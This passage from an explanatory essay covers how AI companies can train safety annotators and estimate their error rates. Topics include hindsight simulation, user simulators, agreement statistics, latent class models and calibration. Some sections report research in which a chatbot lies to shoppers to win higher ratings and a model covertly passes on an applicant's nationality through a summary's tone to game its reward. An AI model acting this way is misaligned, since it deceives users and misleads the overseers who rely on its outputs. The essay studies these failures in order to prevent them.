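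Another approach is to teach people what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items. They could then search simulated luggage effectively for threats without having trained on any. Similarly, an annotator who knows what ordinary requests for security advice look like might notice a request that doesn't fit.

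This may work less well for conversations, because a bag contains a limited range of everyday objects, while people ask chatbots for many strange but harmless things. A company could try it by training some annotators on ordinary conversations and others on confirmed harms, then testing both groups on a type of harm that neither had seen. The test should include many strange but harmless conversations, because an annotator who flags everything unfamiliar would catch the new harm but also flag too many harmless conversations to be useful.

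## Showing annotators the outcome before they label

All the feedback described so far reaches annotators after they have labelled an item and is meant to improve their later judgments. A company can also show them the outcome first. An annotator who knows that a user went on to stalk a former partner will probably flag the reply that gave away the partner's address. The label improves at once, but the annotator may be no better at noticing the next harmful request that is politely worded. To find out, the company would have to test the annotator on new conversations without showing the outcomes.

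Real outcomes also arrive too late for some labels. A company can correct a training set months later, but it can't wait for an attack before deciding whether to call the police. It could have a language model simulate what might happen next and show the simulation to the annotator.

### Displaying information and training people

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested displaying information and training people in separate experiments. Participants watched a delivery vehicle take two routes across a grid, gaining and losing points, and chose the route they preferred. They could judge a route by its outcome, the points it collected, or by the quality of its decisions, meaning how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones.

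In the first experiment, with 124 people, some participants saw one of these two figures beside each route. Their choices moved towards whichever figure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. In the second, with ten people in each group, participants learned to work out one of the figures and then chose without seeing it. Their choices also moved towards the figure they had learned.

When people trained on one game and were tested on another, only those who had learned to count points carried the habit over. Those who had learned to assess decisions reported more trouble concentrating, and their choices did not change reliably. Safety annotators' work is much closer to judging a chatbot's decisions than to counting points, so training them may be harder than giving them the answer.

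### Foresight value and hindsight value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to give replies that people rate highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this can go wrong when people rate advice before they know how it turned out. Raters have to predict the result, and the chatbot's words influence their prediction, so the chatbot can get a better rating by making them too optimistic.

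Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, has a language model simulate what the user does next and what comes of it. The evaluator sees this before giving a rating. The two approaches reward different quantities:

foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all possible states s

hindsight value = sum of P(s) × U(s) over all possible states s

A state s is one way the world might be, such as the television having 8K resolution. U(s) is how well the user would fare in that state, given their decision. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after reading the chatbot's reply, and P(s) is the probability the simulator assigns to it. If the simulator computes P(s) without the conversation as input, a lie in the reply can change only b(s).

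For example, a shopper needs an 8K television, and the cheapest one has a 20% chance of being 8K. Buying it is worth 1 if it is 8K and −1 if it isn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. An honest chatbot says the listing doesn't give the resolution, so the shopper buys nothing. A dishonest one says the television is 8K, so the shopper is now 95% sure and buys it, expecting a value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Someone rating the conversation on the spot will prefer the lie. The simulator still uses the 20% chance, which gives the purchase an expected value of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, so the honest reply scores higher, at 0.

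The simulator's estimate does not have to be exact. If it put the chance at 40%, the purchase would be worth −0.20 and the honest reply would still be rated higher, but at 60% the purchase would be worth 0.20 and the lie would be rated higher. Liang and colleagues point out that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's estimates, because its replies don't affect them. But a chatbot trained on thousands of these ratings could learn which products the simulator overrates and recommend those.

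### The shopping study

The feedback that trained the chatbots came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the shopper, simulated the outcome and chose which of two chatbots had served it better. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each kind of advice. They also asked people to make the same choice in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few scenarios the majority's true rate of agreement with the model could be as low as about 69%.

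Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to try the finished chatbots in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features. They questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

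| Result | Trained on immediate feedback (RLHF) | Trained on simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the person buys a product that fails the requirement and 0 if they buy nothing. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the price of the cheapest qualifying product divided by the price paid.

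The chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, although one chatbot's customers did much worse. Learning the outcome lowered that chatbot's average rating by more than a point. The hindsight-trained chatbot's immediate ratings already correlated with true utility, so people could judge honest advice fairly well before learning the outcome.

These participants were not training a model, and nobody tested whether they judged their next chatbot any better. The outcomes they saw were also facts about the products rather than a simulator's predictions. The study therefore gives good evidence that simulated outcomes can improve a language model's feedback, but it did not test whether they improve human annotators' labels.

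In automated shopping tests with a smaller chatbot, hindsight feedback worked nearly as well with a small simulator as with a large one. Immediate feedback led to a true utility of −0.71, hindsight from the large simulator led to 0.18, and hindsight from the chatbot's own small model led to 0.12.

An outcome may not show whether a different answer would have been better. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only a $950 model qualified, although a $770 model also had them. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so the outcome looked good. Safety annotators would have the same problem with a refusal. If a chatbot refuses to help a worried relative and no harm follows, the outcome won't show what a helpful reply could have achieved.

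### Simulating what an unknown user will do

In the shop, the product table already contained the decisive fact. A safety label often depends on what the user intends, which no table records. The person trying to mislead the annotator is also usually the user, not the chatbot. A simulator can ignore a chatbot's claims about a television, but it can't ignore the user's account of why they want an address, because that may be the only evidence about them. If a stalker poses convincingly as a worried relative, the simulator, like the annotator, may treat the story as true.

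The simulator's mistakes do more damage when harm is rare. The table below uses a hypothetical simulator that predicts a bad outcome in 90% of the cases where one would occur and in 5% of the others. Each row covers 10,000 cases.

| Task | Real bad outcomes | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, where half of purchases disappoint | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |
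| Safety, where 2% of conversations lead to harm | 200 | 180 | 490 | 73% |

Annotators who trusted this simulator would make good shopping labels but flag hundreds of harmless conversations. They would also agree with one another, because they all saw the same false predictions.

A safety simulator also has to look much further ahead than a shopping simulator, because a shopper finds out about the television as soon as it arrives. Liang and colleagues prove that evaluators who see N steps into the future give ratings close to those of someone who sees everything, if N is large enough. The part they haven't seen can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the possible range of value, where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If each day counts 1% less than the previous day, the unseen part can account for up to 73% of that range after a 30-day simulation, and up to about 9% after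 one of eight months.

### How well models imitate users

Recent tests suggest that simulated users would often get the real user's behaviour wrong. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. On a scale of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative, seldom pushed back when the chatbot made a mistake, and rated the service too favourably.

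This kind of error is dangerous for safety work because a simulated user who politely accepts a refusal is a poor guide to a real one who gets angry and tries again. Most of the models in these studies are no longer current, but Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more faithful.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that a chatbot's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. If simulated harms were also less accurate for some groups of users, labels would be wrong more often for those groups.

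A hindsight simulator must also predict whether the user will follow the advice. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared models' choices with published figures on how often people rely on an AI's answer instead of looking it up. The most accurate model, one of several older open ones, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average.

### Simulated consequences in safety work

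*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest follow-up on safety. Its system uses a language model to write chains of events that might follow from a piece of advice, identify the groups affected, and then revise the advice. In one test, an engineer asked for software that would detect an emissions test and temporarily adjust the engine to pass it. The original reply explained how to build it. After the system predicted investigations and a public outcry, the revised reply advised against it. The request copied the Volkswagen emissions scandal with the names and dates removed, but the model may still have recognised the story.

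Sun and colleagues also built a set of 100 prompts whose dangers are not obvious. A language model wrote possible long-term consequences for each prompt. Annotators checked whether these consequences made sense, then used them and their own knowledge to label the prompt. This applies the method to human safety labels, but nobody labelled the same prompts without the consequences, so it is unknown whether seeing them improved the labels.

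The system improved on other methods by more than 20% on these prompts. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because the labels also drew on predicted consequences, which favors a system that predicts them. If the simulator missed a consequence, the labels could miss it too, and the test would then count the system's mistake as a correct answer.

Its errors also matter for safety labels. Of the errors the researchers found in the simulated chains, 71.6% were causal, such as an event that would not really have led to the next. The system doesn't properly model how uncertain each step is, which annotators most need to know when harm is rare. It also did worse when users hid a harmful request in a long story. Its replies beat those of a standard step-by-step reasoning method 95% of the time on a set of mostly direct requests, but only 61% of the time on a set that included many disguised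 ones.

### Reasonable replies that end badly

Seeing the outcome first exposes annotators to the outcome bias described earlier. They may flag a kind, sensible reply because the user hurt themselves that night, or pass a reply that gave the user a former partner's address because the user never went there.

Simulating many endings would cancel out some of this luck, but only if harm appeared as often in the simulations as in reality. If one in 1,000 users who ask for an address goes on to stalk someone, 100 accurate simulations have a 90% chance of containing no stalking. It would be better to give the annotator an estimated probability than a story. But a trustworthy estimate would have to come from audits and confirmed cases, and a company that had those would gain little from the simulator.

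Asking annotators to judge the decision and ignore the result may not be enough. In another of the route experiments, with nine people in each group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question they asked. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices slightly towards the points, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect, perhaps because people were already judging the decisions. The researchers suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since winning a lottery is better than losing it even if buying the ticket was a mistake. An annotator could separately record what followed a reply and whether the chatbot should have given it.

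In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise another objection to outcome-based feedback, which is that it can reward methods an evaluator would have rejected. They trained a model to summarise loan applications, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. When they scored each summary by the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone.

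Farquhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to approve a step because it looks sensible in advance, not because it worked. This guards against multi-step schemes but, as they acknowledge, not against a single deceptive reply, which is the problem that hindsight simulation addresses. For annotators who judge one reply at a time, the bigger worry is that the simulator lacks information about the user. A good result could hide a method that the policy forbids when annotators judge an AI agent's work on a long task.

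### Running the code first

Code is the best candidate for showing annotators the outcome first, because a company can run it instead of simulating the outcome. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where people see two AI-written programs run, and can test them, before voting for the better one. The researchers also asked 15 language models to predict over 4,700 of these votes. Thirteen models were more accurate when they received the results of running the code, but two were less accurate, including one whose accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

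Part of the improvement may have come from giving the models the same evidence as the voters. Zhuo and colleagues did not compare people who saw the programs run with people who only read the code. But a successful test would settle whether an exploit works on the tested version of the software, whatever the annotator had thought beforehand.

If annotators always see the test result first, the company can't learn how well they read code, and they get no practice at predicting what the code does. The company could instead follow the order of the shopping study: ask for a label and a stated probability, reveal the result, then ask for a final label. The final label can go into the training set. The company can use the first label and probability to measure the annotator's accuracy and calibration, and the first label is also a better guide to how the annotator will do on code that nobody has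 time to run.

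## Estimating annotators' error rates without the true label

A company can run a piece of code to find out whether an annotator judged it correctly, but it has no such test for most safety labels. It can still learn something about annotators' error rates if several of them label the same items. The methods come mostly from medicine, where researchers often have to compare diagnostic tests without knowing for certain which patients are ill.

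### Agreement when harm is rare

The simplest approach is to measure how often annotators agree, but a high figure can mean very little. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalFarm*, asked image generators for hateful scenes with cartoon characters in place of people. Two annotators independently judged whether each of the 13,124 resulting images was hateful, and agreed on 96.0% of them. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56. The published totals imply these counts:

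| First two annotators | Images |
|---|---|
| Both said hateful | 12,239 |
| Disagreed | 521 |
| Both said not hateful | 364 |

Annotators labeled almost every image hateful, so two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 91% of the time. When one annotator called an image hateful, the other agreed 98% of the time, compared with only 58% when one called it not hateful. Harmful items are rare in an ordinary safety queue, so annotators there could agree this poorly about harm while agreeing on nearly everything else.

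The formula for Cohen's kappa, given earlier, also subtracts chance agreement, which for two annotators is:

chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a and b are the shares of items that each annotator flags.

Suppose two annotators each catch 70% of harmful conversations and flag 3% of harmless ones, and make their mistakes independently. They label 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful.

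| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags | 107 | 327 |
| First annotator passes | 327 | 9,239 |

The two annotators agree on 93.5% of conversations, but chance alone would give 91.7%, so kappa is 0.21. If half the conversations were harmful, the same two people would agree on only 76%, but kappa would rise to 0.48. A company that moved annotators to a queue with a higher share of harmful conversations after a feedback programme could easily credit the feedback with the rise in kappa.

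This also makes studies hard to compare. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5% agreement on how a chatbot should handle risky requests and answers, well below the 96% for the cartoon images. But its annotators chose among four actions that all came up fairly often, and kappa was 0.755.

Xie (2013) describes a second problem with kappa, which can be higher when annotators flag very different numbers of items. Suppose two annotators agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 if they flag 60 and 70 items, but 0.26 if they flag 60 and 30, even though they clearly apply different thresholds in the second case.

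Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) proposed a more stable measure called AC1. *DialToM* (2026), a dataset that tests whether models can predict how a conversation will develop, uses it for this reason. But AC1 would be 0.93 for our two annotators and 0.91 for two people who flagged the same number of conversations at random. When harm is rare, it would be more useful to report agreement on positive and negative labels separately, a suggestion that *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) attributes to Cicchetti and Feinstein. Our annotators confirm 97% of each other's passes but only 25% of each other's flags.

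None of these measures shows whether annotators are right, so Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) for estimating each annotator's error rates instead.

### Treating the truth as unknown

A latent class model assumes that every item is either harmful or harmless, although nobody knows which. Fitting the model means finding the prevalence of harmful items and the annotator error rates that make the observed labels most likely. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the version now most used for annotation and applied it to several anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

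For a yes-or-no label, the probability of the labels on one item is

L = p × ∏ hⱼ^xⱼ × (1 − hⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ) + (1 − p) × ∏ fⱼ^xⱼ × (1 − fⱼ)^(1 − xⱼ)

Here p is the prevalence, hⱼ and fⱼ are annotator j's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and xⱼ is 1 if annotator j flags the item and 0 if they pass it. The symbol ∏ means multiplying across annotators. The first half of the formula covers the case where the item is harmful, and the second half covers the case where it is harmless. Multiplying L across items gives the likelihood of all the labels.

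Multiplying probabilities across annotators is correct only if their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether an item is harmful, knowing one annotator's label doesn't help us predict another's.

The company starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. It uses the current estimates of p, h and f to calculate the probability q that each item is harmful, which is the first half of L divided by the whole.
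2. It uses these probabilities to update the estimates. The new prevalence is the average of q. An annotator's new hit rate is the sum of q over the items they flagged, divided by the sum of q over all items. The false-alarm rate uses 1 − q in the same way.

Suppose a third annotator, as accurate as the other two, labels the same 10,000 conversations. If the company treats the majority label as correct, it estimates that each annotator catches 79% of harmful conversations, because it misses the harmful ones that at least two annotators labelled harmless. One round of the two steps lowers the estimate to 75%, and further rounds bring it towards the true 70%. The table shows the model's final result for each conversation.

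| Annotators who flag | Conversations (rounded) | Probability that each is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 114 | 77% |
| 1 | 868 | 4% |
| 0 | 8,950 | 0.06% |

For two flags and a pass, the harmful term of L is 0.02 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.00294, and the harmless term is 0.98 × 0.03² × 0.97 = 0.00086. The harmful term makes up 77% of the total.

The model's most probable label can also differ from the majority's choice. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three annotators choose the same category, but the model gives it a probability of only 11% because the category is uncommon and the third annotator is more reliable.

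The two-step procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", can stop at a solution that is not the best one (*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, 2026). Running it from several starting points reduces this risk. The procedure also often estimates that an annotator is always right or always wrong about some category. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, avoid such implausible results by adding a weak assumption, worth roughly eight observations, that annotators are right about 60% of the time.

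The model does well when its assumptions hold. In a simulation in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote at recovering the true labels. The advantage grew to 8.7 to 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, which is common when harm is rare. But half the simulated items were positive, and every vote was independent.

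Labels can also be accurate when the agreement score is low. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, annotators judged how similar stories were, and alpha was 0.33. A simplified version of the model estimated that individual labels were 78% accurate, and that labels on which two annotators agreed were almost 92% accurate. The organisers call their overall figure of 89% an upper bound because the model's assumptions do not fully hold.

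The model also assumes that there is one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that the model discards the spread of opinion, based partly on 350 conversations that people had labelled for safety. If annotators disagree because of their values, as the psychiatrists described earlier did, the model will treat the minority's view as error.

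### Why three annotators are enough

With R annotators, the model has 2R + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each annotator, plus the prevalence. The data are the shares of items that received each combination of labels. There are 2^R combinations, but the shares must add up to 100%, so only 2^R − 1 of them are independent.

| Annotators | Unknowns | Independent shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
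| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Three annotators are the fewest that provide enough information to estimate the error rates. Their errors must be independent, and each annotator must flag harmful and harmless items at different rates. The company also has to assume that they flag harmful items more often than harmless ones, because swapping the two categories would fit the labels equally well.

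Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, give an example with a fairly rare condition. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for a thickened lining of the lungs. All three saw it in 34 men, and at least one saw it in 179. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the radiologists caught 76%, 64% and 75% of cases.

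These estimates are very imprecise. The three hit rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, so the second radiologist may have been as good as the others. Three annotators are enough for the calculation, but measuring a modest improvement after feedback could take many thousands of items.

### Two annotators and two queues

Many companies can afford only two labels per item. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two can be enough to estimate error rates if the items come from two populations with different prevalence. If each annotator's error rates are assumed to be the same in both populations, there are six unknowns, made up of four error rates and two prevalences. Each population provides three independent shares of items by label combination, which gives six shares for the six unknowns. If the prevalences were equal, the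 second population would only repeat the shares from the first.

They tried this on the results of two tuberculosis skin tests given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. The method estimated that 2.7% of the school district group and 72% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This is encouraging, although these patients came from the same sanatorium study and could not be used to check the false-alarm rates.

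A company could compare an ordinary queue with one that a classifier has filled with suspicious conversations. But annotators tend to demand more evidence when harm is rare, so their error rates will probably differ between the queues. Suppose 2% of conversations in the ordinary queue are harmful, and two equally skilled annotators each catch 50% of those and flag 2.3% of the harmless ones. In the other queue, half the conversations are harmful, and each annotator catches 84% of those and flags 16% of the harmless ones. Hui and Walter's method would estimate a single hit rate of 74% for both queues, so the company would not learn that its annotators miss half the harmful conversations in the ordinary queue. The method would also put the prevalence of harm in that queue at 0.9% instead of 2%.

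It can avoid this particular error by mixing both sources into one queue without telling annotators where each conversation came from, so they will apply the same threshold to both. But the harm in the suspicious group may still be more obvious. Walter and Irwig describe a similar problem with tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, because people in areas where it is more common may have heavier infections that are easier to detect.

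### When annotators make the same mistakes

Two flags and a pass gave a conversation a 77% chance of being harmful if all three annotators judged independently. If the two who flagged it always err together, their flags count as one. The harmful term of L is then 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.3 and the harmless term is 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.97, so the chance that the conversation is harmful falls to 13%.

The model cannot detect this from the labels. If two annotators always gave the same label, it would estimate that they never made a mistake and that the third caught only 25% of harmful conversations, even though all three were equally good. Walter and Irwig warn that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, which makes their error rates look too low and can make an independent colleague look less skilled. They add that this could explain why their second radiologist seemed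 worse than the other two.

This is a serious problem for evaluating feedback. If two annotators attend the same feedback sessions and a third does not, the model may rate the first two higher just because they learned to make the same mistakes.

Feedback can also make annotators all miss the same kind of harmful conversation. Suppose our three annotators learn to recognise warning signs that appear in 160 of the 200 harmful conversations. Each now catches 87.5% of those 160, still independently of the others, but all three miss the other 40, in which the user makes a harmful request politely. Their false-alarm rate does not change.

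| | Before shared feedback | After shared feedback |
|---|---|---|
| True hit rate of each annotator | 70% | 70% |
| Hit rate the model estimates | 70% | 87% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Harmful conversations at least one annotator flags | 97% | 80% |

No annotator has become more accurate overall, and the team catches less harm because its members no longer make up for each other's misses. Both measures still make the feedback look effective.

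AI systems that detect harmful images can share a blind spot. In *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), experts on disability labelled 2,400 AI-generated images of people with dwarfism or impaired vision, all of which existing detectors had classified as safe. The experts judged about 35% of the images harmful, for example because an image gave a blind person mechanical eyes. The detectors' labels alone would have given a latent class model no evidence of this harm.

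With four or more annotators, the company has more information than it needs to estimate the error rates, so it can test whether independent errors would produce the combinations of labels it sees. Walter and Irwig caution that the test may fail to detect a problem, and that a poor fit can have other causes, such as annotators improving over time. The test might reveal that two annotators tend to make the same mistakes, but it would almost certainly not reveal the 40 polite requests, because they look just like the nearly 9,000 harmless conversations that everyone passed.

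*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes another option, a model called GLAD in which the chance of a correct label depends on both the annotator's ability and the item's difficulty. GLAD may help if annotators disagree on difficult items, but it can't identify an item as difficult if they all confidently give it the same wrong label.

Medical researchers sometimes add terms for errors that two tests are likely to share. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, allowed for dependence between two of its four tests because both measured the same biological process. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are related, based on how they work. A company can do this for annotators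 because it knows who trained together and who received the same feedback. It can also look for unexpected groups. *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980) used kappa to find clusters among ten anaesthetists.

A better approach would be to collect labels that are less likely to share errors. Hui and Walter suggest that assuming independent errors is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. For safety labels, a company could combine an annotator who reads the conversation with a system that uses only the account's behavior. It could also recruit annotators from different places and train them separately, although they would still share the written policy and any mistakes in it.

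Background material can make annotators' errors less independent. In the study of cartoon images, annotators first saw the descriptions or original pictures that the hateful images were based on. This helped them recognise stereotypes, but they all knew what each image was supposed to convey, so their agreement does not show how well people would recognise the stereotypes without help.

### Labelling the same item twice

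Showing annotators an item again after they have forgotten it also helps distinguish lapses of attention from settled habits. If an annotator with a 70% hit rate and a 3% false-alarm rate made independent errors each time, they would flag only about 25% of the conversations they had flagged before, no more than a colleague would. If they always repeated their first decision, they would flag all of them again, even though their hit rate would be the same.

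We can therefore compare how often annotators repeat their own flags with how often colleagues confirm them. If an annotator repeats 80% and a colleague confirms 25%, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences in how they read the policy or interpret warning signs, which feedback might change. If the annotator repeats only 30%, lapses are the main problem, and spending more time on each conversation or combining several labels would probably help more than feedback.

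A latent class model can also use repeat labels. One of Dawid and Skene's anaesthetists rated each patient three times, and Pullin and colleagues' software accepts such data. But three labels from one person are as informative as labels from three people only if the person's errors are independent, because an annotator who made the same mistakes every time would appear to make none.

When harm is rare, the company should repeat a larger share of the conversations the annotator flagged than of those they didn't, and account for this in the analysis. If it repeated 1,000 random conversations, our annotator would have flagged only about 43 of them the first time. The company should also withhold the correct answers to the repeated items until the annotator has labeled them again.

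Effective feedback should make annotators less consistent with their earlier labels for a while, because they will stop making some of the old mistakes. A company that repeats items labelled before the feedback programme should therefore compare the changes in labels with those in a control group. It should then repeat items first labelled after the programme began, to see whether the annotators are now labelling consistently.

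### What verified items add

A small set of items with known labels can expose a blind spot that would stay hidden in thousands of unverified labels. Suppose the company gives the three annotators from the feedback example 50 conversations it knows are harmful. If their errors were independent and their hit rate were 87%, all three would miss about one conversation in 500. With the blind spot, all three will miss the same ten or so of the 50. Even two shared misses would be good evidence that the model is wrong.

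Verified items are also more informative than unverified ones. A company can estimate a hit rate of about 70% from 50 conversations known to be harmful, with a standard error of six or seven percentage points. The estimates from the three radiologists' unverified labels for 1,692 X-rays, about 90 of which probably showed the condition, had standard errors of at least 11 points.

The 50 conversations have to be representative of all harm, so the company cannot simply take them from cases that annotators flagged. A random audit would avoid this problem, but at a prevalence of 2%, experts would have to read about 2,500 conversations to find 50 harmful ones.

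A company can also use verified items within the statistical model. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, which is too few to estimate error rates from one population. It used 400 human labels to set the statistical model's starting estimates. With so little other information, the results depend heavily on those estimates and on the assumption that both language models were fairly accurate.

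*VGGSounder* (2025), which presents a dataset of videos with sound, keeps the labels of trusted items fixed throughout the calculation and uses annotators' errors on those items as the starting estimates for the rest. This prevents later rounds from overruling the trusted labels. But those labels came from five independent annotations of each item, so a mistake common to all five would count as the truth.

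Expert reviewers can share mistakes with annotators too, especially if they wrote the training material. Their errors can also make annotators look worse than they are. Hui and Walter describe a study that treated a physician's diagnosis as correct, and so counted some of the physician's errors as errors by the computer program it was testing. When the only check is another person's opinion, the company should include the expert in the model as another fallible annotator. It should fix the true label only for items with strong independent evidence, such as an exploit that worked.

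## Scoring annotators' confidence without the true label

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe an annotator's yes-or-no labels, but they don't show whether the annotator knows which labels to trust. Suppose an annotator gives a conversation an 80% chance of being harmful, and nobody ever finds out what the user did. A calibration table shows how many of the annotator's 80% conversations proved harmful, so this one can't be counted. If the company scores the annotator against something other than outcomes, the annotator is no longer estimating the chance of harm.

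### What "80% likely harmful" could mean

Take a chatbot that answers a polite request for a former partner's new address. The 80% might refer to:

- a hidden fact: the user will go on to stalk the former partner
- a later expert verdict: a specialist who reads the conversation will call it harmful under the policy
- the share of people who would call it harmful if the company asked many of them.

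Perhaps 10% of these users become stalkers, a specialist would flag 95% of such conversations, and 40% of people would object. The annotator's 80% is then far too high as the chance that the user becomes a stalker, too low as the chance that a specialist would flag the conversation, and twice the share of people who would object. If the company doesn't specify which of these it wants annotators to estimate, two annotators can give different numbers without disagreeing.

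Expert verdicts are the easiest to obtain, because the company can pay for them. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) describes a cheap way to use them with AI models. Experts label a small subset of the items, and the method uses these labels to correct the model's stated confidence on the rest, separately for each group of items. Correcting each group separately would matter for human annotators too, because someone who overstates harm by 20 points in violent fiction and understates it by 20 points in fraud could look perfectly calibrated overall.

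An annotator calibrated to experts will reproduce their mistakes. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) offers a guarantee about how many of an AI system's claims have support, but it holds only for the labels used in calibration, which missed about one in three unsupported claims. Suppose safety experts also miss a third of harmful conversations and never flag harmless ones. If 30% of a group of conversations are harmful, the experts will flag 20%, and an annotator who correctly states 30% will appear to overestimate harm.

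### When people disagree about the answer

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that comparing confidence with the majority label is a mistake if the confidence is meant to estimate the share of people who would choose that label. Suppose 60% of people would call each of 100 conversations harmful, and an annotator states 60% every time. The majority label is "harmful" for all 100, so the annotator looks underconfident by 40 points even though every estimate is exactly right.

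Baan and colleagues showed this on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. A hypothetical classifier whose probabilities matched the split of votes exactly had a calibration error of 0.25 against the majority label. A real classifier, which matched only 74% of the majority labels, had a lower error, 0.14. A standard adjustment cut the real classifier's error to 0.03, but its average distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. For a yes-or-no label, this distance is the gap between the stated probability and the share of people who said yes.

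Scoring annotators against a majority vote would also teach them to exaggerate. If 70% of people would flag an item, a panel of five will have a majority for flagging it about 84% of the time, so an annotator scores best by stating 84%. As the panel grows, the best answer approaches 100%. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) reports that classifiers trained to match annotators' consensus similarly put most of their probability on a single label.

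Measuring the share of people who would flag an item takes many labels. If the true share is 70%, the share among five people is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and among 100 people by about 5. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) could not find a hate speech dataset with more than five labels per item for *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. Instead, they trained a small model of each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 items, and combined the models' predictions to estimate the crowd's view. A company whose annotators have each labelled thousands of conversations could do the same.

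A team that only wants to score annotators can compare each stated probability with one label from a randomly chosen person. Because the Brier score rewards honest probabilities, annotators then do best by giving their honest estimate of the share of people who would flag the item. One label is a poor estimate of that share for a single item, but the errors average out over many items. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for AI classifiers. On four test sets, two of which used synthetic labels, adjusting confidence with one label per item worked as well as using the full distribution of labels.

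The share also depends on whom the company asks. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, uses the Brier score to compare a model's confidence with each annotator's own labels, which can show whose judgements the model resembles most. Even a perfectly measured share only reflects people's opinions. If 40% of people object to giving out the address, the company still doesn't know how many of these users are stalkers.

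### Surrogate scoring rules

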